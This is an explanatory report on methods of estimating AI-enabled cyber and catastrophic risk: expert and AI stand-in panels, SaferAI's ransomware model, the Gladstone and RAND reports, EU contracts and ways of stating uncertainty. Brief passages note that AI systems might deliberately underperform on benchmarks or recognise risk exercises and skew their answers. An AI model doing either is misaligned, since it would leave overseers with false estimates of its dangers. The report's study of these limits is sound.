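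SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. An estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Superforecasters then led the experts in an online discussion of their answers, and the experts made a second round of estimates. The scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

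The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert apparently didn't notice the baseline and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates. In each run it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Many runs produce a spread of possible yearly damage. The values multiplied in a run all come from the same person, whereas Bates's simulation mixed answers from different people. In the ransomware results, the average increase in risk was higher than the increase in more than three-quarters of the runs, because a few runs had enormous damage.

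Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They call the results illustrative and say they published specific values so that experts can find out exactly where they disagree.

### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine scenarios, because running nine panels one after another would have taken 72 weeks. For all nine scenarios, it had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

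In the ransomware scenario, the stand-ins' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and at some levels of AI ability the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the stand-ins'.

The stand-ins estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason they gave was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. However, Murray and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to how the stand-ins expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline for some loss is a 90% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $50 million, which averages $5.9 million. A stand-in that answers "$1 million to $2 million" lowers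 the average to about $1.5 million, even if the answer was meant to indicate no change. Someone who saw only the final figure would conclude that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put SaferAI's ransomware questions to panels made up of two other AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz was also one of Murray's co-authors.) They too found close agreement with the human experts on probabilities and less on quantities. One gap came from the wording of the question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. SaferAI was asking how AI would change the $550,000 figure, but four of the five stand-ins on each panel started from 30% of that, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

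Lorenz and Fritz could read the stand-ins' reasoning, find a misunderstanding that had cut the answer by more than two-thirds, and run the panel again. With human experts, they would have had to reconvene the panel to correct the same mistake, which is a good argument for using stand-ins.

The range reported by a panel of AI stand-ins for experts is less trustworthy. When one AI model played all the experts, their estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before discussion and by 0.5 afterwards. When different AI models played the same expert, the estimates still differed by 4.4 points. A narrow range from a single model's panel therefore shows mainly that the model's answers are consistent, and a buyer should ask for results from at least two models.

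Agreement with human experts is not a demanding test either. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average on the same questions, while GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. Jackson and colleagues, in a September 2026 paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also worry that AI systems are here estimating the danger of systems like themselves. More capable systems may recognise the exercise and skew their answers.

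### What multiplication does to uncertainty

Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If the evidence allows anything from 10% to 60% for each step, the overall chance could be as low as 0.01% (all four at 10%) or as high as 13% (all four at 60%). A sixfold uncertainty about each step becomes a roughly 1,300-fold uncertainty about the result.

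A simulation usually gives a much narrower range. Suppose each step is equally likely to be 10%, 30% or 60%, and the computer draws a value for each of the four steps separately. All four are 60% in only one run out of 81, because a high value for one step is usually combined with a low value for another. About seven runs in eight give a result between 0.06% and 3.2%, and the average is 1.2%.

Separate draws make sense only if learning that one step is easier than expected should not change the estimates for the others. With AI it usually should change them a lot, since a system that is unexpectedly good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. If the four steps always move together, a third of the runs give 0.01%, a third give 0.8% and a third give 13%. The average is then 4.6%, nearly four times as high as with separate draws. In this example, assuming independence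 makes the range too narrow and the average too low.

SaferAI reduces the problem in two ways. Its experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, because criminals who get through the early steps are probably skilled. Its simulation also draws every factor in a run from the same expert's estimates. SaferAI acknowledges that it otherwise treats the factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues say that this assumption is common in current risk models and rarely justified. Modelling the dependence takes more work, because someone has to estimate how closely each pair of factors moves together, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of factors. Five factors have ten pairs, and ten factors have 45. Poor estimates of these relationships may add more uncertainty than they remove.

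Every factor depends on the benchmark scores, and a score is too low if the testers didn't try hard enough or the AI system deliberately underperformed. Every estimate in every scenario would then be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* leaves this possibility out of its calculations, but predicts that it would affect the results more than any number in the model.

### Would it be better to ask for the total?

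Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote an earlier risk management framework with SaferAI's staff, thinks a simpler question would give a better answer. In a public exchange with SaferAI, Roger suggested showing cybersecurity experts a new AI system and everything it can do, then asking how much damage they expect in a year.

Experts who answer that question can allow for things the multiplication leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will take them up. As losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, the easiest targets will run out, and a government might step in. In the invented example, the expected takings from one attempt rose from $25,000 to $48,000, which should attract newcomers, but in the model the number of groups is a separate guess and defences never improve. Roger would still have experts explain their forecasts, with rough models if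 they like, because that makes the forecasts easier to audit.

SaferAI replied that its experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate a total may each be picturing a different attack. Its main defence was that a risk model shows where the risk comes from. In the invented example, the damage rose by a factor of about 3.5 (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.2). SaferAI divides up such an increase by taking the logarithm of each multiplier, which attributes 38% to the higher success rate and 33% to the extra attempts per group, with the remaining 29% split equally between the extra groups and the larger damage. A company can use that breakdown to decide what to defend. SaferAI also found that the steps at which attackers most often fail change as AI improves, which a total would not have shown.

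Roger was not persuaded that easier agreement is an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but would disagree about the total, they disagree about how the pieces fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the model themselves. SaferAI's staff accepted part of this. They said they didn't know whether the accuracy gained from narrow questions is lost when the answers are combined, and that the fixed picture of attack and defence is probably the biggest drawback of their models. They hope to use both methods and check them against each other, but so far have lacked the expert time and money.

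Roger probably has the stronger argument about the final figure, and SaferAI about what a model is useful for. Anyone who commissions a model can get some of the benefit of both approaches by asking the same experts to estimate the total before they see the model's result, which adds one question to the 50. If the experts say $500 million and the model gives $86 million, either the model is missing something or the experts have overlooked something, and whoever commissioned the model can ask them which.

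### Why the scenarios don't add up to a total

A regulator that sets a limit on the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks needs an estimate of the total risk, and SaferAI doesn't have one. Its lists of attackers, targets and methods can be combined in 560 ways. The team dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and kept nine scenarios. Adding up the risks from those nine leaves out all other attacks, including ones nobody has seen yet, such as AI agents hijacking self-driving cars.

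Scaling up the nine doesn't work either, because nobody knows what share of the total each one represents. Suppose the regulator's limit is $1 billion a year for all attacks. If ransomware against small companies makes up a tenth of the total, its share of the limit is $100 million, and the invented estimate of $86 million is within it. If it makes up a fiftieth, its share is $20 million, and the same estimate is more than four times that.

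Some scenarios also draw on the same pool of criminals. SaferAI modelled ransomware against small and large companies separately, to see whether AI helps attackers move on to bigger targets. A group that moves should then be counted only in the large-company scenario, but experts who estimate each scenario by itself may count it in both.

Average losses can be added across scenarios if no loss is counted twice, but worst cases can't. If each of the nine scenarios has a 5% chance of causing more than $100 million of damage in a year, the chance that all nine do so in the same year is about one in 500 billion if they are unrelated. It is 5% if a single cause, such as the release of a powerful new AI system, drives them all.

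*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that decision-makers would ideally have a figure for total risk, but that SaferAI gave up breadth because experts could only judge detailed scenarios. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is useful for comparing threats or safeguards. It can also show that a system exceeds a risk limit, because if nine scenarios together exceed the limit, the total does too. But it can't show that a system is safe, which is what a developer seeking approval would want to show.

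### Several models, wide bands and underwriters

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes larger Bayesian networks than SaferAI's simple ones. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects that gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes. The proposed networks include defences as well as attacks, because they are meant for judging whether a threat has crossed a risk threshold. The workshop paper, which researchers from both teams wrote together, describes the drawbacks of this approach. The number of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of causes, so an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers responding to defenders who are responding to attackers.

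Many of the workshop's participants doubted that more detail is worthwhile when data are so scarce, since a detailed model can look accurate while resting on guesses. They favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Yearly damage might be $20 million in one model and $2 billion in another, but if safeguard A prevents more harm than safeguard B in both, that is a reason to buy A first. It doesn't show whether A is worth $50 million. The agreement also counts for less if both models use the same benchmarks or treat defences as fixed.

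Nobody has yet checked any of these models against events, but this could be done for ransomware. One of SaferAI's models predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice, once AI can do every BountyBench task. If that rise doesn't happen, it would count against the model. It would be hard to say which AI system caused a rise, though, because AI and crime both change so fast. Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing individual steps with trials that compare novices with and without access to an AI system.

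*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids precise values because data are lacking. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands that span powers of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They look for harms by working through a list of the system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, instead of starting from a few chosen scenarios. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

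Bands suit the evidence better than "0.8%" does, but multiplying them gives a wider band. The likelihood is the chance that a dangerous ability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that harm follows. If assessors can say only that each of these is between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in 1,000, which covers three tenfold bands. An assessor who ticks only the middle band has given a single risk figure in coarser form. Wide bands can also hide progress, because a safeguard that cuts a risk from 0.8% to 0.4% may leave it in the same band. The report card combines only the risks that the assessors identified.

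The "dark speculation" proposal is meant for disasters that nobody has thought to model. Writers produce detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and loss for each. Separating the two jobs makes sense because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is a poor judge of how likely it is. Underwriters are also used to working out who would bear a loss and which losses would happen together.

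The underwriters would still be guessing, because there are no past claims to consult. The total would also depend on how many stories the writers wrote. Ten new stories at 0.1% each would add about one percentage point to the estimated chance of catastrophe, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. To prevent that, the underwriters would have to start with a probability for disasters nobody has described yet and subtract each new story's probability from it.

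## Buying a number from an outside contractor

Governments often pay outsiders to estimate the risks of AI, usually because they have too few people who can do it themselves. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also cited expertise when it hired Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, to find and recruit experts for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. The department asked for an organisation with "the required technical specialisation" in its award notice, *International Resource* (2025). Stotles' listing of the contract, also titled *International Resource*, gives its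 value as £720,000.

Buying can also be faster than recruiting and training an in-house team. DSIT sought bids for work on methods to spot and monitor AI risks to critical national infrastructure. Bids closed on 5 December 2025, the department chose RAND Europe two weeks later, and the six-month contract started on 5 January 2026. The price was £348,959, according to the award notice (DSIT, 2026).

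An outside contractor may hear things that an official would not. The consultancy Gladstone AI, which interviewed AI company staff for the US State Department, told reporters that many of the staff had serious worries about safety but expected to lose their influence over decisions if they went public. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, called the firm a "de-facto clearing house" for such concerns (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*).

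Hiring a contractor also gives officials some protection, because a department can cite the report and still disown it if it becomes inconvenient. Gladstone and RAND both printed a notice in their US government reports that the contents do not necessarily reflect official views.

### Gladstone AI's 4% to 20%

The State Department commissioned Gladstone in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The firm had four people and was a year old. Gladstone described the job as the first assessment of "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI", in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. That description doesn't mention a probability. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction* that Gladstone had briefed officials as senior as cabinet secretaries before it "happened upon" a State Department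 team that shared its view of how important larger models would be. The contract was worth $250,000, according to Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*.

Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people and produced a report of nearly 300 pages, released in March 2024. Most of its effort went into a plan. In the executive summary of *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) propose emergency safeguards, a regulator that can license AI developers, legal liability for damage caused by AI, and international controls on the AI supply chain. They call the "timescale and degree of risk" "highly uncertain" and give no probability. They argue for a wide margin of safety and compare the options by how long someone would need to train, from scratch, a model as good as the current best.

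Gladstone thought AI companies might have reasons to exaggerate how soon they would build human-level AI, so it privately asked a few technical staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident could have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers, given in the full report, ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased.

Reporters handled the caveats better than one might expect. CNN's Egan included both in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, as did The Business Standard's reprint, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*. Perrigo's article for TIME left out the range. But Egan opens by saying that the findings came from interviews with more than 200 people, and mentions Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction a few paragraphs before the 4% to 20% range.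 A hurried reader could easily conclude that 200 experts had put the chance of extinction that year at up to 20%.

According to Krietzberg's article for TheStreet, one of the two Harrises wrote on X after publication that Gladstone had asked only "5-10" people, that the 20% was "slightly more anomalous", and that people working on the most advanced systems "gave higher numbers in every case". By then the range was already in circulation. Sumability's *Report Warns of 'Extinction-Level Threat'*, a summary of the CNN story, gives the estimate in one bullet point with no caveats. It attributes the estimate to "AI labs" rather than to a few of their employees, and it changes the deadline from "in 2024" to "by 2024".

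Even with its caveats, the range is hard to interpret because it depends on what "global and irreversible" means. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if the phrase meant something like 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, Mowshowitz's own estimate for 2024 would have been near the low end. If it meant human extinction, the figures were "crazy high". Gladstone's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't settle which was meant, because it covers events "up to and including" extinction.

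The range also doesn't show where most of the answers were. If seven people had answered 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 20%, the median would be 6%. If they had answered 4%, 15%, 16%, 18%, 18%, 19% and 20%, the median would be 18%, but the range would be the same. The respondents also may not have meant their figures as literal odds. Axios made the same point about p(doom) figures inside AI labs.

Unlike most catastrophe forecasts, this one could be checked within ten months. No AI disaster on that scale occurred in 2024, but that is only weak evidence about who was right. Someone who thought 4% and 20% equally likely to be right beforehand should afterwards favour 4% by about 55 to 45, because a year without such a disaster had a 96% chance under one figure and an 80% chance under the other. Ten such years in a row would move the odds to about 86 to 14. Gladstone could have made the exercise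 more useful by asking the same people the same question every year, with a definition precise enough for someone to judge the result.

There is little sign that the range affected any decision. A State Department official told Egan that the report did not represent the government's views, and a White House spokesperson praised the executive order that President Biden had already signed. Neither response would have been different at 2% or 40%. The report's limits on the computing power used to train AI caused more argument. Mowshowitz criticised them as too strict, and a member of the Gladstone team replied that they were only examples and that the report had several disclaimers saying so. Mowshowitz answered that a warning has to appear everywhere a reader might see the number by itself, and that people will probably treat the example as a proposal anyway.

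### RAND's report without a probability for AI

RAND had a client with a much clearer legal reason to want numbers. The 2022 Act requires Homeland Security to give Congress expert estimates of the total catastrophic risk over 30 years, and the department passed the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, responded with a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". (This is Anu Narayanan of RAND, not the Princeton Narayanan who wrote with Kapoor.)

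They give two reasons. The first is that the evidence is too thin for many of the threats and AI is entirely new, so they would have low confidence in a probability "derived from any source for the foreseeable future". That includes expert elicitation, which they expect to fall short for risks that are very new or poorly understood. The second is that people multiply probability by consequence mainly to compare risks. The six threats in the report arise in such different ways, and have such different evidence, that they think comparing them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

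RAND did give numbers where it had them. It puts the chance of a volcanic supereruption at about one in 15,000 a year, and expects an asteroid big enough to devastate the whole planet about once in 10 million years. For nuclear war, it reports that published estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80%. A 30-year total based on these figures would have been very imprecise. Over 30 years, the supereruption contributes about 0.2% and the asteroid about three in a million, while an 80% chance of nuclear war over a century, spread evenly, is about 38%. The total would therefore be anywhere from about 0.2% to about 38%, before adding pandemics, climate change or AI.

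For AI, RAND supplied a description instead of a probability. It calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", which usually means that analysts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Willis and colleagues say the likelihood depends on human decisions about safety and use, and that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They describe the most significant consequences as AI making nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, destabilising governments and economies, and possibly leaving humans without power over their future. They list ways to reduce the risk, including human oversight of important decisions, monitoring after release, keeping the ability to withdraw a system, and pausing development until safety protocols exist.

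This follows an approach that some researchers call storylines. For each threat, the analyst asks how it would unfold, what the effects would be, what people could do and how good the evidence is. An official can then see which steps are well understood and where to intervene. This doesn't require a probability, and it is more useful than "4% to 20%" to somebody choosing safeguards.

RAND's argument about evidence is stronger than its argument about comparison. Forecasters and specialists differed eightfold on the probability of extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament, and changes in question wording shift the answers a great deal, so low confidence in elicited figures seems right. But RAND reported a spread of estimates for nuclear war despite low confidence in them, and it could have done the same for AI. A department with one budget also has to compare threats that arise in different ways.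 RAND's chart shows how far each threat's effects would spread and how good the evidence is, but not which threat is most likely.

It also lists measures to improve response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI, because the possible routes to disaster and their outcomes are so uncertain. That seems wrong. Not knowing how a disaster would happen is a reason to make preparations that would help in almost any disaster, such as the stocks of food and medical supplies that RAND recommends for nuclear war.

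A client comparing RAND's report with another contractor's needs to check how each defines its terms. Willis and colleagues call uncertainty "aleatory" if research could in principle resolve it and "epistemic" if the answer is unknowable. Most of the field uses the words nearly the other way round. A client who missed this might think RAND was advising against research on the questions where research would help most.

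### What European and British buyers have ordered

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, wants contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess risks, according to the European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The budget is about €9 million. Five of the six lots each cover one kind of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks to society. The sixth pays for software to test AI systems that act on their own.

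The contractors for the five risk lots have broadly similar tasks. They run workshops with the AI Office that must produce "a risk model, risk scenarios, as well as corresponding thresholds". They build tests that only the Commission can see, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and report template. They also carry out extra evaluations on request, such as measuring how much an AI system helps a would-be attacker, and regularly brief the Commission on new models and incidents. The notice contains no request for the probability of a catastrophe. A threshold could be a probability, but it could also be a level of ability, such as completing a certain step in making a weapon.

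The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, whose ransomware model multiplies expert estimates together. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The group has to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced AI models over three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to break the safeguards of AI models (red-teaming). SecureBio (2026) describes the award as its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

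The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risk. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis has to develop an approach to risk modelling, tools for finding and assessing risks, and a technical kit for checking compliance, and to produce regular monitoring reports. The project runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, which lets a company express its risk estimate as a percentage, a range or a word.

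This way of buying is slower than hiring a firm to write one report. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported that the Commission opened the tender in May 2025, and licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists 25 August as the date for bids. FAR.AI announced its award the following February, six months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. But the AI Office should end up with models and tests that it can run again when a new AI system appears, whereas a percentage in a report starts to go out of date once it is published.

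In October 2025 DSIT also awarded SaferAI £63,542.92 to review how the UK government's AI Security Institute assesses risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the award notice, records a single bid and no call for competition, and gives the reason as "absence of competition for technical reasons". SaferAI may well have been the best choice, but it is a leading advocate of quantitative risk modelling, so a recommendation from it that the institute quantify more would be hard to accept as neutral.

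### Does payment favour giving a number?

RAND declined to give a probability for AI, even though it had a paying client and the client was acting under a law that called for estimates. This is the best evidence against the worry that contractors will sell an estimate even when they lack support for it.

However, RAND may have been unusually free to decline. It runs a standing research centre for Homeland Security, and its reputation matters more to it than any one report. A young firm of four people needs the next contract more, and a percentage gets attention. Gladstone volunteered its range; by its own account, the State Department had asked for an assessment of risk. On the day the report was released, one of its three authors, Mark Beall, left to start what he called the first "AI safety Super PAC", a fund for political campaigning. None of this shows that Gladstone inflated anything.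 It published the warning about bias itself, and one of the report's authors disclosed how few people Gladstone had asked, though only after the report came out.

People who aren't under contract also often put percentages on extinction. Evan Hubinger posted a p(doom) on X, and thousands of researchers have filled in surveys. Payment therefore can't be the main reason such figures exist, though it may affect which ones reach officials.

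Payment could also push a contractor away from numbers, because a cautious consultancy that wants to keep a client might well prefer words. The 4% to 20% range could have embarrassed Gladstone within a year, whereas nobody will ever be able to show that "deeply uncertain" was wrong. RAND's caution looks sincere, because it gave numbers where it had evidence, but a buyer can't always tell whether a contractor has refused to give a number on principle or for convenience.

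Two reports with different clients and remits aren't enough to establish how strong these pressures are. The list of deliverables probably puts more pressure on a contractor than the fee does. If a contract lists a threshold as a deliverable, a contractor who concludes that no threshold is defensible has to explain its absence, and supplying a weak one is easier. In both cases, the choice of contractor could also have shaped the answer before anyone was paid. The State Department team hired a firm that already agreed with it about the importance of AI, and the AI Office has a risk-modelling specialist working on its risk models.

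Some buyers have tied rewards to accuracy instead. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 in which Philip Tetlock's team identified the first superforecasters, and it could score the forecasts. A simple scheme of this kind would pay $1,000 × (1 − (q − x)²) for each forecast, where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. If they believe p but state q, they expect to earn $1,000 × (q − p)² less. For example, someone who believes 5% but states 20% expects to earn $22.50 less.

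The scheme barely works for rare events. A contractor who believes the risk is 0.1% but reports 1% exaggerates it tenfold and loses eight cents on average. Payment by results can therefore keep a contractor honest about next year's fraud losses, but not about a catastrophe, even if the buyer is willing to wait for the outcome.

### Terms for the contract

Since the fee can't guarantee an honest figure for a catastrophe, the buyer has to rely on the other terms.

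The contract should define the event in words that a stranger could apply afterwards. "An incident with global and irreversible effects" is too vague for that. A much better definition is "a single incident between 1 January and 31 December in which an AI system's actions or advice cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage". The contract still needs to name someone to decide what counts as the AI's contribution, and to state an assumption about what governments will do in the meantime. If the contractor thinks the buyer's definition is poor, it should propose a better one before asking anyone for estimates.

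If the figure comes from a survey, the buyer should ask for an anonymous list of every respondent's answer as well as the summary. The contractor should also report how many people it approached, how it chose them, how many replied, and what kind of work they do. With ten respondents, the list fits on one line. These details would have shown whether Gladstone's 20% was an outlier and how many people were in the group, which readers instead had to learn from a post on X. If the figure comes from a model, the buyer should ask for a list of the inputs that marks which are data and which are guesses.

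A request for "a range" is ambiguous. It could mean the lowest and highest answers from different people, the interval that each person thinks plausible, or the uncertainty in an average. Someone whose best guess is 4% might consider anything from 0.1% to 30% possible, so the range of a group's best guesses can be much narrower than the range each member considers possible. The contract should require the contractor to say what kind of range it is reporting each time, and to report the middle of the answers as well as the ends.

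A general declaration of conflicts of interest is not enough, because so few organisations do this work. The consortium for one EU lot contains six of them, and a rule against hiring anyone with a known position on AI risk would exclude almost everyone. It is more practical to ask each contractor who else pays it, whether it hopes to sell follow-up work that depends on the answer, and whether its staff plan to campaign on the subject. The lead researchers can also write down their own estimates before they begin, so that readers know if a study that arrives at 15% was led by someone who started at 15%. The buyer can then pay a second reviewer who leans the other way. A cheaper option is for the contractor to have outside experts challenge its analysis and recommendations, as Gladstone did with weapons experts from across the US government.

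The contractor should have the right to publish the whole report even if the client dislikes the result, and the client should not be able to release the number without the rest. Caveats should be in the same sentence as the figure, for the reason Mowshowitz gave. For example, "seven employees of AI companies, asked informally, gave answers from 4% to 20%" is short enough for most summaries to quote in full and difficult to shorten into a claim about what "AI labs" think. Gladstone warned that developers who know a test's questions in advance can adjust a model to pass it, so the AI Office has good reason to keep its tests private. The contractor should still disclose how it turned the test results into an estimate of risk.

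Finally, the contract should allow "no estimate" as an answer to any question, for the same fee, so that the contractor isn't under pressure to give a number it can't support. Because a lazy contractor could abuse this option, the contractor should have to explain what evidence is missing and what it would cost to get. It should also say whether the existing evidence rules anything out. For example, a contractor that can't choose between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 20% may still be able to tell an official that the risk is above one in 1,000, which may be all the official needs to know.

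The client also has an obligation to remember that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the probability is low, as Willis and colleagues warn. This is easy to forget once the report is reduced to a row in a budget table.

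## Reporting one figure, a range or something else

After a panel, a model or a contractor produces an estimate, someone has to decide how to state it. Suppose a company asks how likely it is that criminals using AI will do at least $1 billion of damage in a single cyberattack next year. The same analyst could give all of the invented answers below on the same day.

| Answer | What the reader learns | What is lost |
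|---|---|---|
| "3%" | The best estimate, ready to use in a calculation | Whether it rests on data or a hunch |
| "0.2% to 10%" | How rough the estimate is | Which values in the range are likeliest |
| "An even chance that it is below 1.5%, and one chance in 20 that it is above 10%" | How likely the different values are | Whether data or the analyst supplied the shape |
| "3%, low confidence" | The best estimate and a judgement of the evidence | How far the estimate might move |
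| "Low" | That the analyst isn't very worried | What number the analyst had in mind |
| "Belief 0.5%, plausibility 84%" | How much evidence there is for and against | Which probability to act on |

### Ranges and distributions

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, ranks nine ways of stating uncertainty by precision. The most precise is a full distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value. Ranges and words such as "likely" rank lower, and the two lowest are leaving the uncertainty out and denying that there is any.

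The reliability of a range depends on the method used to produce it. One survey of households put violent deaths in the Iraq war up to June 2006 at 601,027, with a 95% range from 426,369 to 793,663. Another survey gave 151,000, with a range from 104,000 to 223,000. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one must exclude the true number. Such ranges mostly account for chance variation in sampling. Van der Bles and colleagues note that unrepresentative samples and inaccurate answers may add more uncertainty than chance does and are harder to measure.

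When a range has no best estimate, people are also tempted to take the middle. In the example, the analyst thinks the risk is 3%, but the midpoint of the 0.2% to 10% range is 5.1%.

A distribution prevents that mistake, and an insurer can use it to work out the chance that a policy will lose money. But an analyst who knows only that the risk is between 0.2% and 10% has to guess the distribution's shape. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 5.1%. If every doubling is equally likely, so that 0.2–0.4% is as likely as 4–8%, the average is 2.5%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the analyst should say the shape is a guess.

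### Confidence grades and words

A confidence grade describes the strength of the evidence behind a probability estimate, separately from how likely the event is. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone might also give a 50% chance, with low confidence, to an event they know nothing about.

In practice people mix up probability and confidence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The report listed standard terms for probability, but its key judgements used confidence levels instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin was trying to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the National Security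 Agency thought this less likely or just had weaker evidence. Someone supplying a figure can avoid this confusion by saying what their confidence level means for it, for example "3%, but a year of research could easily move this to 0.2% or 10%".

Using words alone is riskier. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report later said they had expected people to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) sums up a large body of research as finding that people vary considerably in how they interpret words such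 as "likely" and "unlikely". Numerical ranges are also open to interpretation, though, because people's existing views on climate change or gun laws affect which part of a range they think most likely.

Some organisations define the words they use to describe risk. When the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, calls something "likely", it means a probability of 66–100%. The International Agency for Research on Cancer attaches no number to "probably carcinogenic". Its categories grade the evidence that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, which is why processed meat is in the same category as cigarettes. An AI company that rates a risk "moderate" should say whether it is grading the probability, the damage or the evidence.

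Words with defined probability ranges can still be too coarse for rare disasters. The lowest of the seven bands in the 2015 US intelligence guidelines runs from 1% to 5%, so the guidelines have no word for one in 1,000 or one in a million. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe is over which of those numbers is right.

### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise numbers are worth having, using 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Volunteers made the forecasts between 2011 and 2015, in the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters. The researchers rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language. With three categories (low, medium and high), for example, anything above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts using the Brier score,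 which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better.

Rounding forecasts to two categories made the average score 31% worse, and rounding to three made it 12% worse. Rounding to seven equal categories made it about 2% worse, and rounding to the seven bands of the 2015 guidelines made it 0.7% worse. Superforecasters' scores worsened by 562% with two categories, 236% with three, 40% with seven equal categories and 6% with the 2015 bands.

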